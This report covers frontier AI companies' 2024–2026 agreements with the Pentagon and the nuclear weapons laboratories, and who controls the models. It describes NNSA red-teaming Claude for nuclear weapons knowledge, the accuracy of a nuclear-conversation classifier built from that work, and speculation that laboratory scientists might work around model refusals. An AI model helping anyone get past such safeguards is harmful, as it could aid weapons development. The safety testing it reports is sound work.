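# Frontier AI companies' contracts with US defense and energy agencies, 2024–2026

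## How US agencies obtain AI models, and what decides who controls them

Since 2024, US defense and energy agencies have signed a series of agreements to use the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are developed and owned by private companies known as frontier AI companies. Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok) have dealt most with the agencies. The government parties are the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, and the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons and their laboratories. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with all four companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic,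 Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower.

Frontier AI companies usually sell agencies access to a model rather than a copy of it. The customer sends requests and receives the model's answers. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that companies guard because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Companies also write usage policies, which set rules for what customers may do with the model, and train the model to refuse certain requests. An agency that pays for a model can therefore still depend on the developer for whether it runs, what it will answer and how it behaves after the next update.

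The military has faced this kind of dependence before. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the lawyer Trope writes that the Army and Air Force could not maintain several aircraft and an armored Humvee as planned because they had never obtained rights to the technical data. With AI, the degree of dependence is determined mostly by the form of the agreement and whose computer the model runs on.

### The forms of agreement, from firmest to loosest

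An ordinary procurement contract is the most binding type of agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets many of its terms. The agency must normally let suppliers compete, and losing bidders can protest. The government may end the contract whenever it chooses ("termination for convenience"), but the supplier has no matching right. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause requires the supplier to keep working until a dispute is resolved, even if it believes the government broke the contract. Stopping would also damage the supplier's past-performance record, which officials consult before awarding new contracts.

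For the four agreements of 2025, the Pentagon used a looser kind of contract, the prototype agreement. Legally, this is an "other transaction", which is binding but is not a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), it is exempt from many of the rules on how agencies solicit offers, publish awards, hold competitions and check prices. Officials and the company negotiate most terms from scratch.

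Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the Pentagon may use this form if it meets any one of four conditions:

- At least one "nontraditional" defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
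- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the form.

The term "nontraditional" is broad enough to include Microsoft. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, places the company in that category, with $1.7 billion from such agreements between fiscal years 2021 and 2024. Congress also defined "prototype" broadly, to include any "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a finished chatbot with millions of users can qualify if its military use is new. If the Pentagon expects a project to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must justify in writing the use of such an agreement. Above $500 million, a more senior official must do so, and the defense committees of Congress get 30 days' notice.

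A prototype agreement is often valuable to a company because of the production work that can follow. If the Pentagon chose the company by competition and the company completed the prototype successfully, the Pentagon may award it that work without another competition, even if the original request for proposals never mentioned production. Congress has since widened a related route, the "commercial solutions opening", in which the Pentagon describes a problem and invites companies to propose solutions. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) explains that the winner of an openly competed opening can now receive sole-source production work for any commercial product or service. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* adds that the law previously covered only "innovative" ones and that officials must still justify the award.

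Follow-on work can have very high spending ceilings. GAO describes a ten-year production agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion, that the Army gave Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets. After technical trouble, the Army shrank the program and decided to hold a new competition. AI agreements can also have ceilings far above the money committed. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the journalist Poulson found that the Pentagon had obligated, or committed, $2 million under OpenAI's $200 million agreement.

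Outsiders have trouble tracking these agreements. Other transactions do not appear on USAspending.gov, the main public record of federal spending, and Poulson reports that the procurement database that does list them now requires a login. The U.S. Code's *Research projects* exempts a company's proposal, and the business plans and technical information it submitted in confidence, from disclosure under freedom-of-information requests for five years. That exemption does not cover the signed agreement, though an agency may find other grounds to withhold parts of it. Congress's auditors may inspect the records of agreements that pay more than $5 million, but generally not those of a company that had no other auditable government agreement in the year before.

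The Pentagon argues for using other transactions because companies with the best technology often avoid ordinary contracts, put off by special accounting systems, slow awards and claims on their intellectual property. Its spending through other transactions grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them a default for buying software. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, object that the government gives up protections against overcharging and lets companies keep more rights in technology that it paid them to develop. The Pentagon's program offices seem to share some of the concern about cost. Of 18 weapons programs that GAO examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly to see what they were paying for.

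The terms on disputes may matter more than the price in deciding who controls a model. A legal briefing by the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025) lists the Contract Disputes Act among the laws that do not apply to other transactions, so any duty for a company to keep working during a dispute has to come from the agreement itself. The same flexibility lets the company and the government negotiate whether the agreement includes the company's usage policy.

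A cooperative research and development agreement is looser still, because neither side buys anything. Under the U.S. Code, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but not money. The company may contribute any of these, as well as money. The government normally receives a free, permanent license to inventions from the joint work, but this license does not cover a model the company had already built. The laboratory must keep the company's trade secrets confidential, and it may withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years, or in some cases longer. If a contractor operates the laboratory, as at the nuclear weapons laboratories, the parent agency must approve the agreement first.

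The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the government-wide price schedule. Agencies order from it, as from a catalog, at prices GSA has already negotiated (Washington Technology, *GSA adds global AI providers to the schedule*, 2025). GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in August 2025. Agencies don't have to buy a listed product, but an order creates a binding contract. Prices were almost zero at first. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency. By September 2026, GSA was offering ChatGPT at a discounted rate that depended on usage, and was renewing other companies' introductory offers case by case as they expired.

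A catalog can also carry rules on use. In March 2026 GSA circulated a draft clause that would have given the government an irrevocable license for "any lawful" purpose. Lawyers call such a license an "all lawful uses" clause, meaning that the law is the only limit on use, regardless of the developer's usage policy. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reports that, under the same draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA retreated from the broad license in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revised clause was still a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding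 Requirements* (2026).

A memorandum of understanding is the least binding type of agreement. It records that two parties intend to work together, lists the subjects they will work on, and may name the people responsible. It normally doesn't require either side to pay or deliver anything. To transfer money or a model, the parties usually sign a more binding agreement.

### Where the model runs

Many agency users reach a model through a commercial cloud, which runs in the data centers of the developer or a partner such as Amazon or Microsoft. The companies keep the weights. The developer may or may not see what users ask, depending on the contract and the host, since a partner may not share its records. The developer or its partner is technically able to change the model or cut off the customer at any time, and only the contract restrains them.

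An accredited government cloud is a separate set of data centers that a cloud company operates and government assessors have approved for official data. A model's weights are stored there, outside the developer's ordinary systems, but the agency does not hold them either. New versions must be approved, which slows both improvements and unwelcome changes. The developer often sees little of how the agency uses the model unless the agreement provides for reports or for company staff with security clearances.

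An agency can also install a model's weights on its own computer. The agency then keeps the logs, and the developer cannot switch the model off remotely. This gives the government the most control it can have without building its own model, but less than ownership would. The license may still forbid copying, modification or particular uses, and the model still has the refusals that the developer trained into it. The agency also has to go back to the company for the next version.

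The sensitivity of an agency's data narrows its options. The Pentagon assigns cloud services an impact level based on the harm that a leak or failure could cause. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, levels 4 and 5 cover increasingly sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret systems go through separate approval. Secret and Top Secret work is done on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet, so developers can't use their usual online monitoring or instant updates there. Toh and Ayoub report that by March 2026 the Pentagon had certified both Claude and Grok for classified systems.

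### What changed in 2024, and what became of it

The companies acted first, by loosening their usage policies. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its own policy that let selected government agencies use its models for purposes such as lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

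In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with a framework that limited how agencies could use it. The framework prohibited some uses and required testing and impact assessments for others it classed as high-impact, such as tracking people for military action based only on biometric markers. Toh and Ayoub thought these limits were weak. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for a year, and renew the waiver indefinitely, if the safeguards created an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Agencies also did not have to tell Congress or the public which high-impact systems they had.

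Those limits no longer apply, because President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. They must also speed up access to models from several vendors, which would make it easier to do without any one vendor.

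The government argues that soldiers need reliable tools that a supplier cannot withdraw in the middle of an operation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also presents the memorandum as a way to keep AI systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Trump required agencies to respect both and ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, but the memorandum itself contains no list of prohibited uses like the one it replaced.

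The memorandum instructs agencies and applies to a company only through the terms that the company signs. It requires that no supplier be able to disable a system. Running the system on a government-owned computer largely meets this requirement, but in a commercial cloud the agency relies almost entirely on a promise that the system won't be disabled. It is unclear from the memorandum whether a refusal that the developer trained into a model before delivery counts as preventing its use.

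### Seven questions to ask of an agreement

In a hypothetical case, an Air Force repair depot signs a prototype agreement with a company called Harrow for Tern, a model that reads maintenance logs and drafts repair orders. Tern runs in an accredited government cloud.

1. Who holds the weights? The cloud company stores an encrypted copy on Harrow's behalf. The depot has none, and could not run Tern if the arrangement ended.
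2. Who decides the permitted uses? The agreement adopts Harrow's usage policy as it stood on the day of signing, with an exception for the upkeep of weapons. Had the depot obtained an "all lawful uses" clause, Harrow's policy would have no force.
3. Who sets refusals and safeguards? Permission on paper does not change how a model behaves. Tern refuses a question about the explosive charges in an ejection seat, because Harrow trained it to avoid explosives. Harrow controls the safety stack (the training, filters and monitoring around the model), so the mechanics wait for Harrow to fix it.
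4. Who can see the usage? The depot keeps the logs, and Harrow receives a monthly count of requests. If someone used Tern to pick targets, Harrow would not know.
5. Who can change or withdraw the model? Harrow may install a new version only with the depot's consent, but may retire the old one after a year.
6. What does the government pay? The ceiling is $40 million. The depot has obligated $3 million, and it is the smaller sum that Harrow can count on.
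7. What can each side do when they disagree? The depot asks to use Tern to rank enemy airfields for attack, and Harrow says no. The agreement contains no duty to keep working during a dispute, so Harrow can threaten to stop. The depot can threaten to end the agreement and take the production work elsewhere, at the price of testing a replacement from the beginning. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over permitted uses in early 2026, with far more at stake.

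## The nuclear weapons laboratories: risk tests and OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California are the three government-owned laboratories that design US nuclear weapons and check that the existing ones still work. They answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), while the military commands the weapons. The laboratories' publicly known dealings with frontier AI companies began with safety tests in 2024. By the summer of 2025, an OpenAI model was running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos.

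### Testing a model for nuclear weapons knowledge

An AI company can check most of its models' abilities by itself, for example by running the programs they write. Testing them on bomb design is different because the examiner has to know the right answers, which are classified. Company staff without access to those answers may be unable to tell a correct response from a confident mistake. Even a list of the questions worth asking could reveal to an outsider which parts of building a weapon are hard.

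In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic's national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, said the company worked with the government because NNSA has experts who know the answers to sensitive nuclear questions. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, made the same case.

In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which meant trying to draw dangerous information out of it. They later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. They worked in a top-secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in one before. Amazon's cloud business helped to prepare Claude for government use. Six months after the tests began, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies, in the since-rescinded NSM-25, to test AI models in classified settings.

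Anthropic did not publish the findings, citing their sensitivity, though it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The public therefore does not know whether Claude ever gave NNSA's testers anything that would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

### The filter for nuclear questions

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides started to build a classifier from what the testers had learned. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes it as a separate AI system that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign, much as a spam filter labels email.

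NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about reactors, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and Anthropic's engineers turned the list into the classifier.

Checking the classifier was harder because NNSA could not share the classified knowledge behind its list, and Anthropic did not use its users' conversations as test material because it had to protect their data. Instead, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the system, and they repeated the process.

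In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic took these results as a sign that the system would not flag prompts from students, doctors and researchers.

The results are weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than they seem. The three percentages are consistent only if roughly 73% of the test prompts were concerning, which leaves some 80 benign prompts in a set of about 300. Zero false alarms on 80 benign prompts is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even a 1% rate would matter in practice. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were a real attempt at weapons work, that rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

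The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to classify them as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's own red team, who were sending Claude deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was switched on. Anthropic reported that the classifier performed well on real traffic but did not give its detection or false-alarm rate there.

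Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the exercise is security theater. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Anthropic worries about more than leaked secrets. The same physics applies to reactors and weapons, and a capable model might help someone piece together public information. NNSA's test results would show which view is closer to the truth, but they remain secret. The classifier has some value either way, because it can identify people seeking such help even if Claude could not provide it.

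The arrangement gave the government influence but not authority over one of Claude's safeguards. NNSA supplied the indicators and checked the labels. Anthropic owns and runs the classifier, and decides how much traffic it covers and what happens to a flagged conversation. Anthropic also planned to offer the method to its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each could choose whether to adopt it. Anthropic calls the arrangement a partnership and does not specify the type of agreement.

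### OpenAI's biology experiment with Los Alamos

OpenAI's safety work with Los Alamos began in June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. The work concerned biological weapons. The researchers studied what a person could do with a model's help, whereas NNSA had studied what a model would reveal.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI model guided people with no expertise through genetically engineering *E. coli* bacteria to make insulin, and then purifying it, in a working biology laboratory. The product is harmless and the method is not secret, so the researchers could test hands-on skill without anyone making something dangerous. They concluded that AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex experiments, for good purposes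 and potentially for malicious ones.

How much it raises that ability is less clear, because Los Alamos's summary gave no number of participants, success rate or comparison with novices working without AI. The result is still more informative than a written quiz, since a model can recite a protocol that a beginner would then get wrong in the lab.

OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. Los Alamos designed the experiment, provided the biological expertise and paid for the study from its Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, which funds research that the laboratory chooses itself. Public money thus covered at least part of a safety study of a private company's product. The laboratory learned about a threat it is supposed to guard against, and OpenAI got a realistic test that it would have had difficulty running alone.

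### How OpenAI's model reached Venado

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos each announced that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, would run on the Venado supercomputer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado with Nvidia in 2024. It has 2,560 chips suited to running large AI models and ranked 19th in the world for speed in August 2025. Scientists at the national laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes, but the new arrangement would put a copy on the government's own machine.

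OpenAI's and Los Alamos's announcements differ in emphasis. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) listed basic science, disease, energy and cybersecurity first, then nuclear work, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. OpenAI called this use "highly consequential" and promised a "careful and selective review of use cases", with safety advice from its security-cleared researchers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put national security in its headline and disclosed that Venado would move to a classified network, which OpenAI did not mention.

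Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026 after the reporter Joshua Keating visited the laboratory, describes an OpenAI representative delivering the weights of o3 in May 2025, with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The model was a successor to o1, which OpenAI had named in January. The precautions protected OpenAI as much as the government.

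For the first few months, scientists used the system for a wide range of research. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a closed network. Vox dates the move to August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote on August 28 only that it had happened earlier in the year. The laboratory also wrote that Venado was now running o3, which it called OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public three weeks before. Such lags are likely on a closed network.

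Microsoft's role is unclear. OpenAI wrote in January that it would "work with Microsoft" on the deployment and called the company its preferred partner for computing infrastructure. Axios reported that the two would deploy the model together. Los Alamos did not mention Microsoft in either of its announcements, nor did Vox in its description of the installation. Microsoft may have supplied software or engineers, or only given its consent under its contract with OpenAI.

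### What the scientists do with it

Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the system and use it from their desktop computers much as anyone else uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

In its own version of the August announcement, NNSA (2025) listed only two specific uses: studying how plutonium ages, which matters because many weapons in the stockpile are decades old, and safeguarding against biological threats. Its acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, spoke more generally of using AI to analyze diagnostic data, plan experiments and run facilities.

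Laboratory officials were more forthcoming with Vox. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, so the laboratories rely on simulation and the records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. Grider described using Venado to give a simulated weapon a defect and blow it up in a thousand different ways. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could help find a less sensitive high explosive or make weapon components cheaper and safer to manufacture.

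Neither Grider nor Lang told Vox which of these jobs OpenAI's model does, and Venado ran physics simulations before it had a chatbot. A language model might write simulation code, read old test reports or suggest materials to try, while conventional programs run the physics simulations. Vox also reports that the old test records are now used to train AI, but it does not say which AI, and nobody has announced that the laboratory retrained o3 on secret data.

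The laboratory's officials see this as a way to keep weapons reliable without detonating any. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, rejected the idea that they were "building Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Aric Hagberg, who heads the computational sciences division, said that for the first time on a really big scale, the laboratory was not leading the technology.

The move to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. Los Alamos plans two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. Vox expected them in the summer of 2026, but in July NNSA (2026) said that a first server would arrive for testing that summer, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

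NNSA did not say whether OpenAI's models would run on them, and it has not announced a successor to o3 on Venado. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department in December 2025, but specific projects need follow-on agreements, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

On June 30, NNSA (2026) announced a second system for classified AI work, a cloud set up with Amazon. It is the first cloud with agency-wide authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data, the category that includes secret information about nuclear weapons design. It will connect NNSA's laboratories and factories and run some of their first AI projects. NNSA did not name an AI model for it. If the weapons laboratories use frontier models through this cloud, they will depend on Amazon as well as the models' developers, whereas they do not depend on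 Amazon for models run on Venado.

### Private companies run the laboratories

The government owns Los Alamos, but a private company, Triad National Security, manages it for NNSA and employs its staff. Other companies run Livermore and Sandia in the same way. The idea, which dates from the Second World War, is that a contractor can recruit scientists and run research more flexibly than a government department can.

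Triad operates Los Alamos under a contract with NNSA, which puts another party between OpenAI and the government. OpenAI wrote that it had signed an agreement "with the U.S. National Laboratories", without specifying whether NNSA, Triad or the operators of all three laboratories signed it. If Triad signed, the agreement is between two private companies. Federal purchasing rules would then apply mainly through Triad's contract with NNSA, and public records of what the government pays Triad may not show what Triad pays OpenAI. If it is a cooperative research agreement, NNSA had to approve it.

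Contractor management also affects how a political decision reaches the scientists. The President can order NNSA to stop using a product, but most of the people using it work for Triad or its counterparts, so NNSA has to pass the order on through its contracts and control of funding.

### What is known about control of the Venado model

Of the seven questions in the previous section, the one about the weights has the best answer in the public record. Los Alamos has a copy on its own closed network. It is not known whether the laboratory may make more copies, for Mission and Vision or for machines at Livermore. All three laboratories use the one installation, which is equally consistent with a strict license and with a shortage of suitable classified computers.

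It is only partly known who can change or withdraw the model. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which examined the same technical issue for Claude on Pentagon systems, Judge Rita Lin accepted unrebutted evidence that a deployed model is static, that Anthropic could not alter it, and that an update means replacing the whole model with a newly trained one. OpenAI should be equally unable to alter a copy of o3 on a closed network. Neither side has disclosed whether OpenAI owes the laboratory newer versions, whether it can demand the weights back when the agreement ends, or whether Los Alamos may retrain the model. Retraining would give the government a version that OpenAI had never tested.

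Little is known about permitted uses beyond OpenAI's promise of a careful and selective review. OpenAI has not explained who conducts the review, whether the company can veto a project, or whether the review continued after Venado moved to a network that most OpenAI employees cannot access. These details matter because OpenAI's general usage policy still banned weapons development after the January 2024 changes. Studying old plutonium might count as maintenance rather than development, but designing a new high explosive for a warhead would be much harder to reconcile with the ban. If the laboratory uses o3 for such design work, the agreement presumably contains an exception.

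Refusals pose a similar problem, because a model trained for the public should refuse many questions about explosives and plutonium, subjects that weapons scientists work on every day. OpenAI may have delivered a version that refuses less, or the scientists may work around the refusals. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said which.

The laboratory presumably keeps the logs. OpenAI's cleared researchers may see some of the work when they advise on safety, but their access rights are not public. The announcements give no price or ceiling and do not establish whether OpenAI charges for the model. They also do not explain what would happen in a dispute. OpenAI could not stop the copy on Venado from running, but it could decline to supply the next one. The quick dependence Grider described would give OpenAI some leverage.

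### Claude at the laboratories after the February 2026 order

Anthropic also supplied Lawrence Livermore. Claude was available across the laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 staff, when President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) also lists Lawrence Berkeley, an Energy Department laboratory outside the weapons complex. Livermore had Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organizations, and used it for research that included nuclear deterrence, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore*.

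Within days, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever that work used Anthropic's AI, and it sent stop-work orders to Anthropic itself, according to government records quoted in Judge Lin's ruling. The instruction to pause work was broad enough to cover the contractor-run laboratories, which NNSA largely funds. The stop-work orders suggest that Anthropic was doing some work directly for NNSA, although the ruling does not identify it. NNSA was less specific in public. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

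The pause soon lost its legal force. On March 26 Judge Lin barred the agencies in the case from enforcing the President's order and from keeping in place any instruction to employees or contractors that implemented it. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), the injunction took effect a week later. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* lists the Energy Department among the agencies bound. The judge left agencies free to stop using Claude for lawful reasons of their own.

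Parts of the government then began to regain access. On April 6, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported that federal workers were getting notices that they could use Claude for Government again. That is a different product from Livermore's, and the report does not mention the laboratories. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled that the Energy Department's order to stop using Claude had been unlawful, and noted that the agencies had complied with the injunction for more than five months.

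NNSA halted work with Claude in early March, but from early April it could no longer rely on the President's order to keep the halt in place. Livermore's scientists could probably use Claude again that spring, though neither NNSA nor Livermore has confirmed it. NNSA also has not disclosed whether the stop-work orders covered its nuclear risk tests, or whether it has tested Anthropic's newer models since. Anthropic could keep using the classifier throughout because it runs on the company's own systems. But the classifier could not replace NNSA's testers, and without them Anthropic would have had to release new models with no one able to check their answers against classified information.

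## Models and products made for government users

Livermore's scientists used Claude for Enterprise, other federal workers had Claude for Government, and intelligence agencies had Claude Gov. These are different products with similar names, and the government products of OpenAI, Google and xAI are just as easy to confuse.

### What "made for government" can mean

A company can adapt an AI model for government users in three ways. It can host the model in an accredited cloud, which lets agencies use it with data they could not send to the public version but doesn't change the model's answers. It can relax its usage policy, which lets an agency do things that other customers may not, although the model may still refuse to help. Or it can train a version that behaves differently, for example by refusing less often.

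The company may be able to withdraw a policy exception unless the contract guarantees it. Retraining lasts longer, because a retrained copy of the model on a classified network keeps its new behavior whatever the company later decides. One product can combine all three kinds of change, and its name rarely indicates which ones it has.

### The same model in an approved cloud

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that an agency sets up in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, either the commercial cloud or the one reserved for government. At its release in January 2025, the product used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, and had many of the features of the ordinary business version. OpenAI's standard usage policies applied. The company called this "self-hosting", but the agency did not receive the model's weights and managed only its own users, settings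 and security on top of a Microsoft service.

ChatGPT Gov was mainly a way around slow security approvals. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for government data, and OpenAI was still working toward approval for ChatGPT Enterprise, its business product. An agency could instead run ChatGPT Gov inside a Microsoft cloud and handle the security requirements itself. Government workers were already using ChatGPT before this version was released. OpenAI counted more than 90,000 users in federal, state and local agencies, who had sent over 18 million messages since 2024, or about 200 each.

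Gemini for Government is also a standard product in an approved cloud. GSA (2025) described a bundle of Gemini models, enterprise search, image and video generation, the NotebookLM research tool, and software that lets staff build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). The bundle runs on Google's commercial cloud, whose products have FedRAMP's "High" authorization for the most sensitive unclassified data. Claude for Government supports work at the same level. In its announcements, GSA did not say that either product has a specially trained model.

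Grok for Government was less adapted to government use than either when it went on sale in September 2025. According to GSA (2025), agencies got access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with xAI engineers to help install them. They could then upgrade to subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's impact levels, with more features and higher usage limits. If agencies had to upgrade to meet those standards, the basic offer was probably close to the ordinary commercial models at a special price.

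### How Claude went from a policy exception to a retrained model

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies the military, to provide Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Palantir built Claude into its software on classified networks. Anthropic said Claude helped agencies there process large amounts of complex data quickly.

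These agencies were using the regular Claude models, but Anthropic could permit them uses that were closed to other customers, under the policy exceptions it had announced that June. Analysts also got access to Claude through two other companies rather than directly from Anthropic. An agency that wanted a different model would also need Palantir to change its software.

Even with such an exception, a model trained for the public may treat the word "Secret" at the top of a document as a sign of a leak and refuse to summarize the document for an analyst authorized to read it.

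In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it offers only to agencies working in classified environments. The company wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also said they better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. A source familiar with the product said the models could run in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Agencies were already using them by then, though Anthropic would not confirm for how long.

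"Refuse less" could mean two things. Anthropic may only have trained the models not to refuse just because a document is marked classified. It may also have made them more willing to discuss weapons and cyberattacks, which secret documents often concern and which the public Claude treats with caution. The news report *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence use* described the models as having "looser guardrails", which suggests the broader change. Anthropic's own wording fits the narrower one better, but the company published no refusal rates or examples with it.

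Anthropic also wrote that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. This is consistent with either reading, because two models can behave differently on the same tests. It is also unclear whether Anthropic held Claude Gov to the same passing standard as its other models.

Of the government products announced by the summer of 2025, Claude Gov is the clearest case of a company training a model to behave differently for the government. Agencies influenced the model through feedback, but Anthropic decided what to change. Refusals became contentious again in 2026, when the disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" came up in connection with OpenAI's agreement for classified networks.

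### Government-wide sales for a dollar or less

In August and September 2025, GSA arranged for agencies to buy products from all four companies for a dollar or less. The sales were part of OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates software prices for the whole government as one customer. Microsoft similarly offered Copilot free for the first year, and the AI search company Perplexity charged $0.25 per agency.

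| Product | Introductory price per agency | Offer due to end | Terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | September 30, 2026 | 50% off usage-based prices until December 31, 2028 |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | September 30, 2026 | 40% off usage-based prices, after a one-month extension |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 | September 30, 2026 | Introductory price extended twice, to February 28, 2027 |
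| Grok for Government | $0.42 | March 14, 2027 | Introductory offer still running |

Sources disagree on the basic terms, including prices and end dates. GSA's online catalog, *OneGov IT*, later listed ChatGPT at $1 per user rather than $1 per agency. An agency of 50,000 people would therefore pay $50,000 instead of $1, although either would be tiny for business software. GSA first announced the Gemini price as valid through 2026, but Carahsoft, the reseller that handled orders, gave an end date of September 30 on its page *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*.

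Some of the low-priced offers excluded or limited access to a company's best models. GSA (2025) promised agencies Anthropic's "frontier models with continuous updates", but according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, the $1 offer covered only the Haiku and Sonnet models, which left out Opus, Anthropic's larger and more capable line. OpenAI included unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days. Google's standard package covered 1,000 users per agency, and Google added more users at no charge during the promotion.

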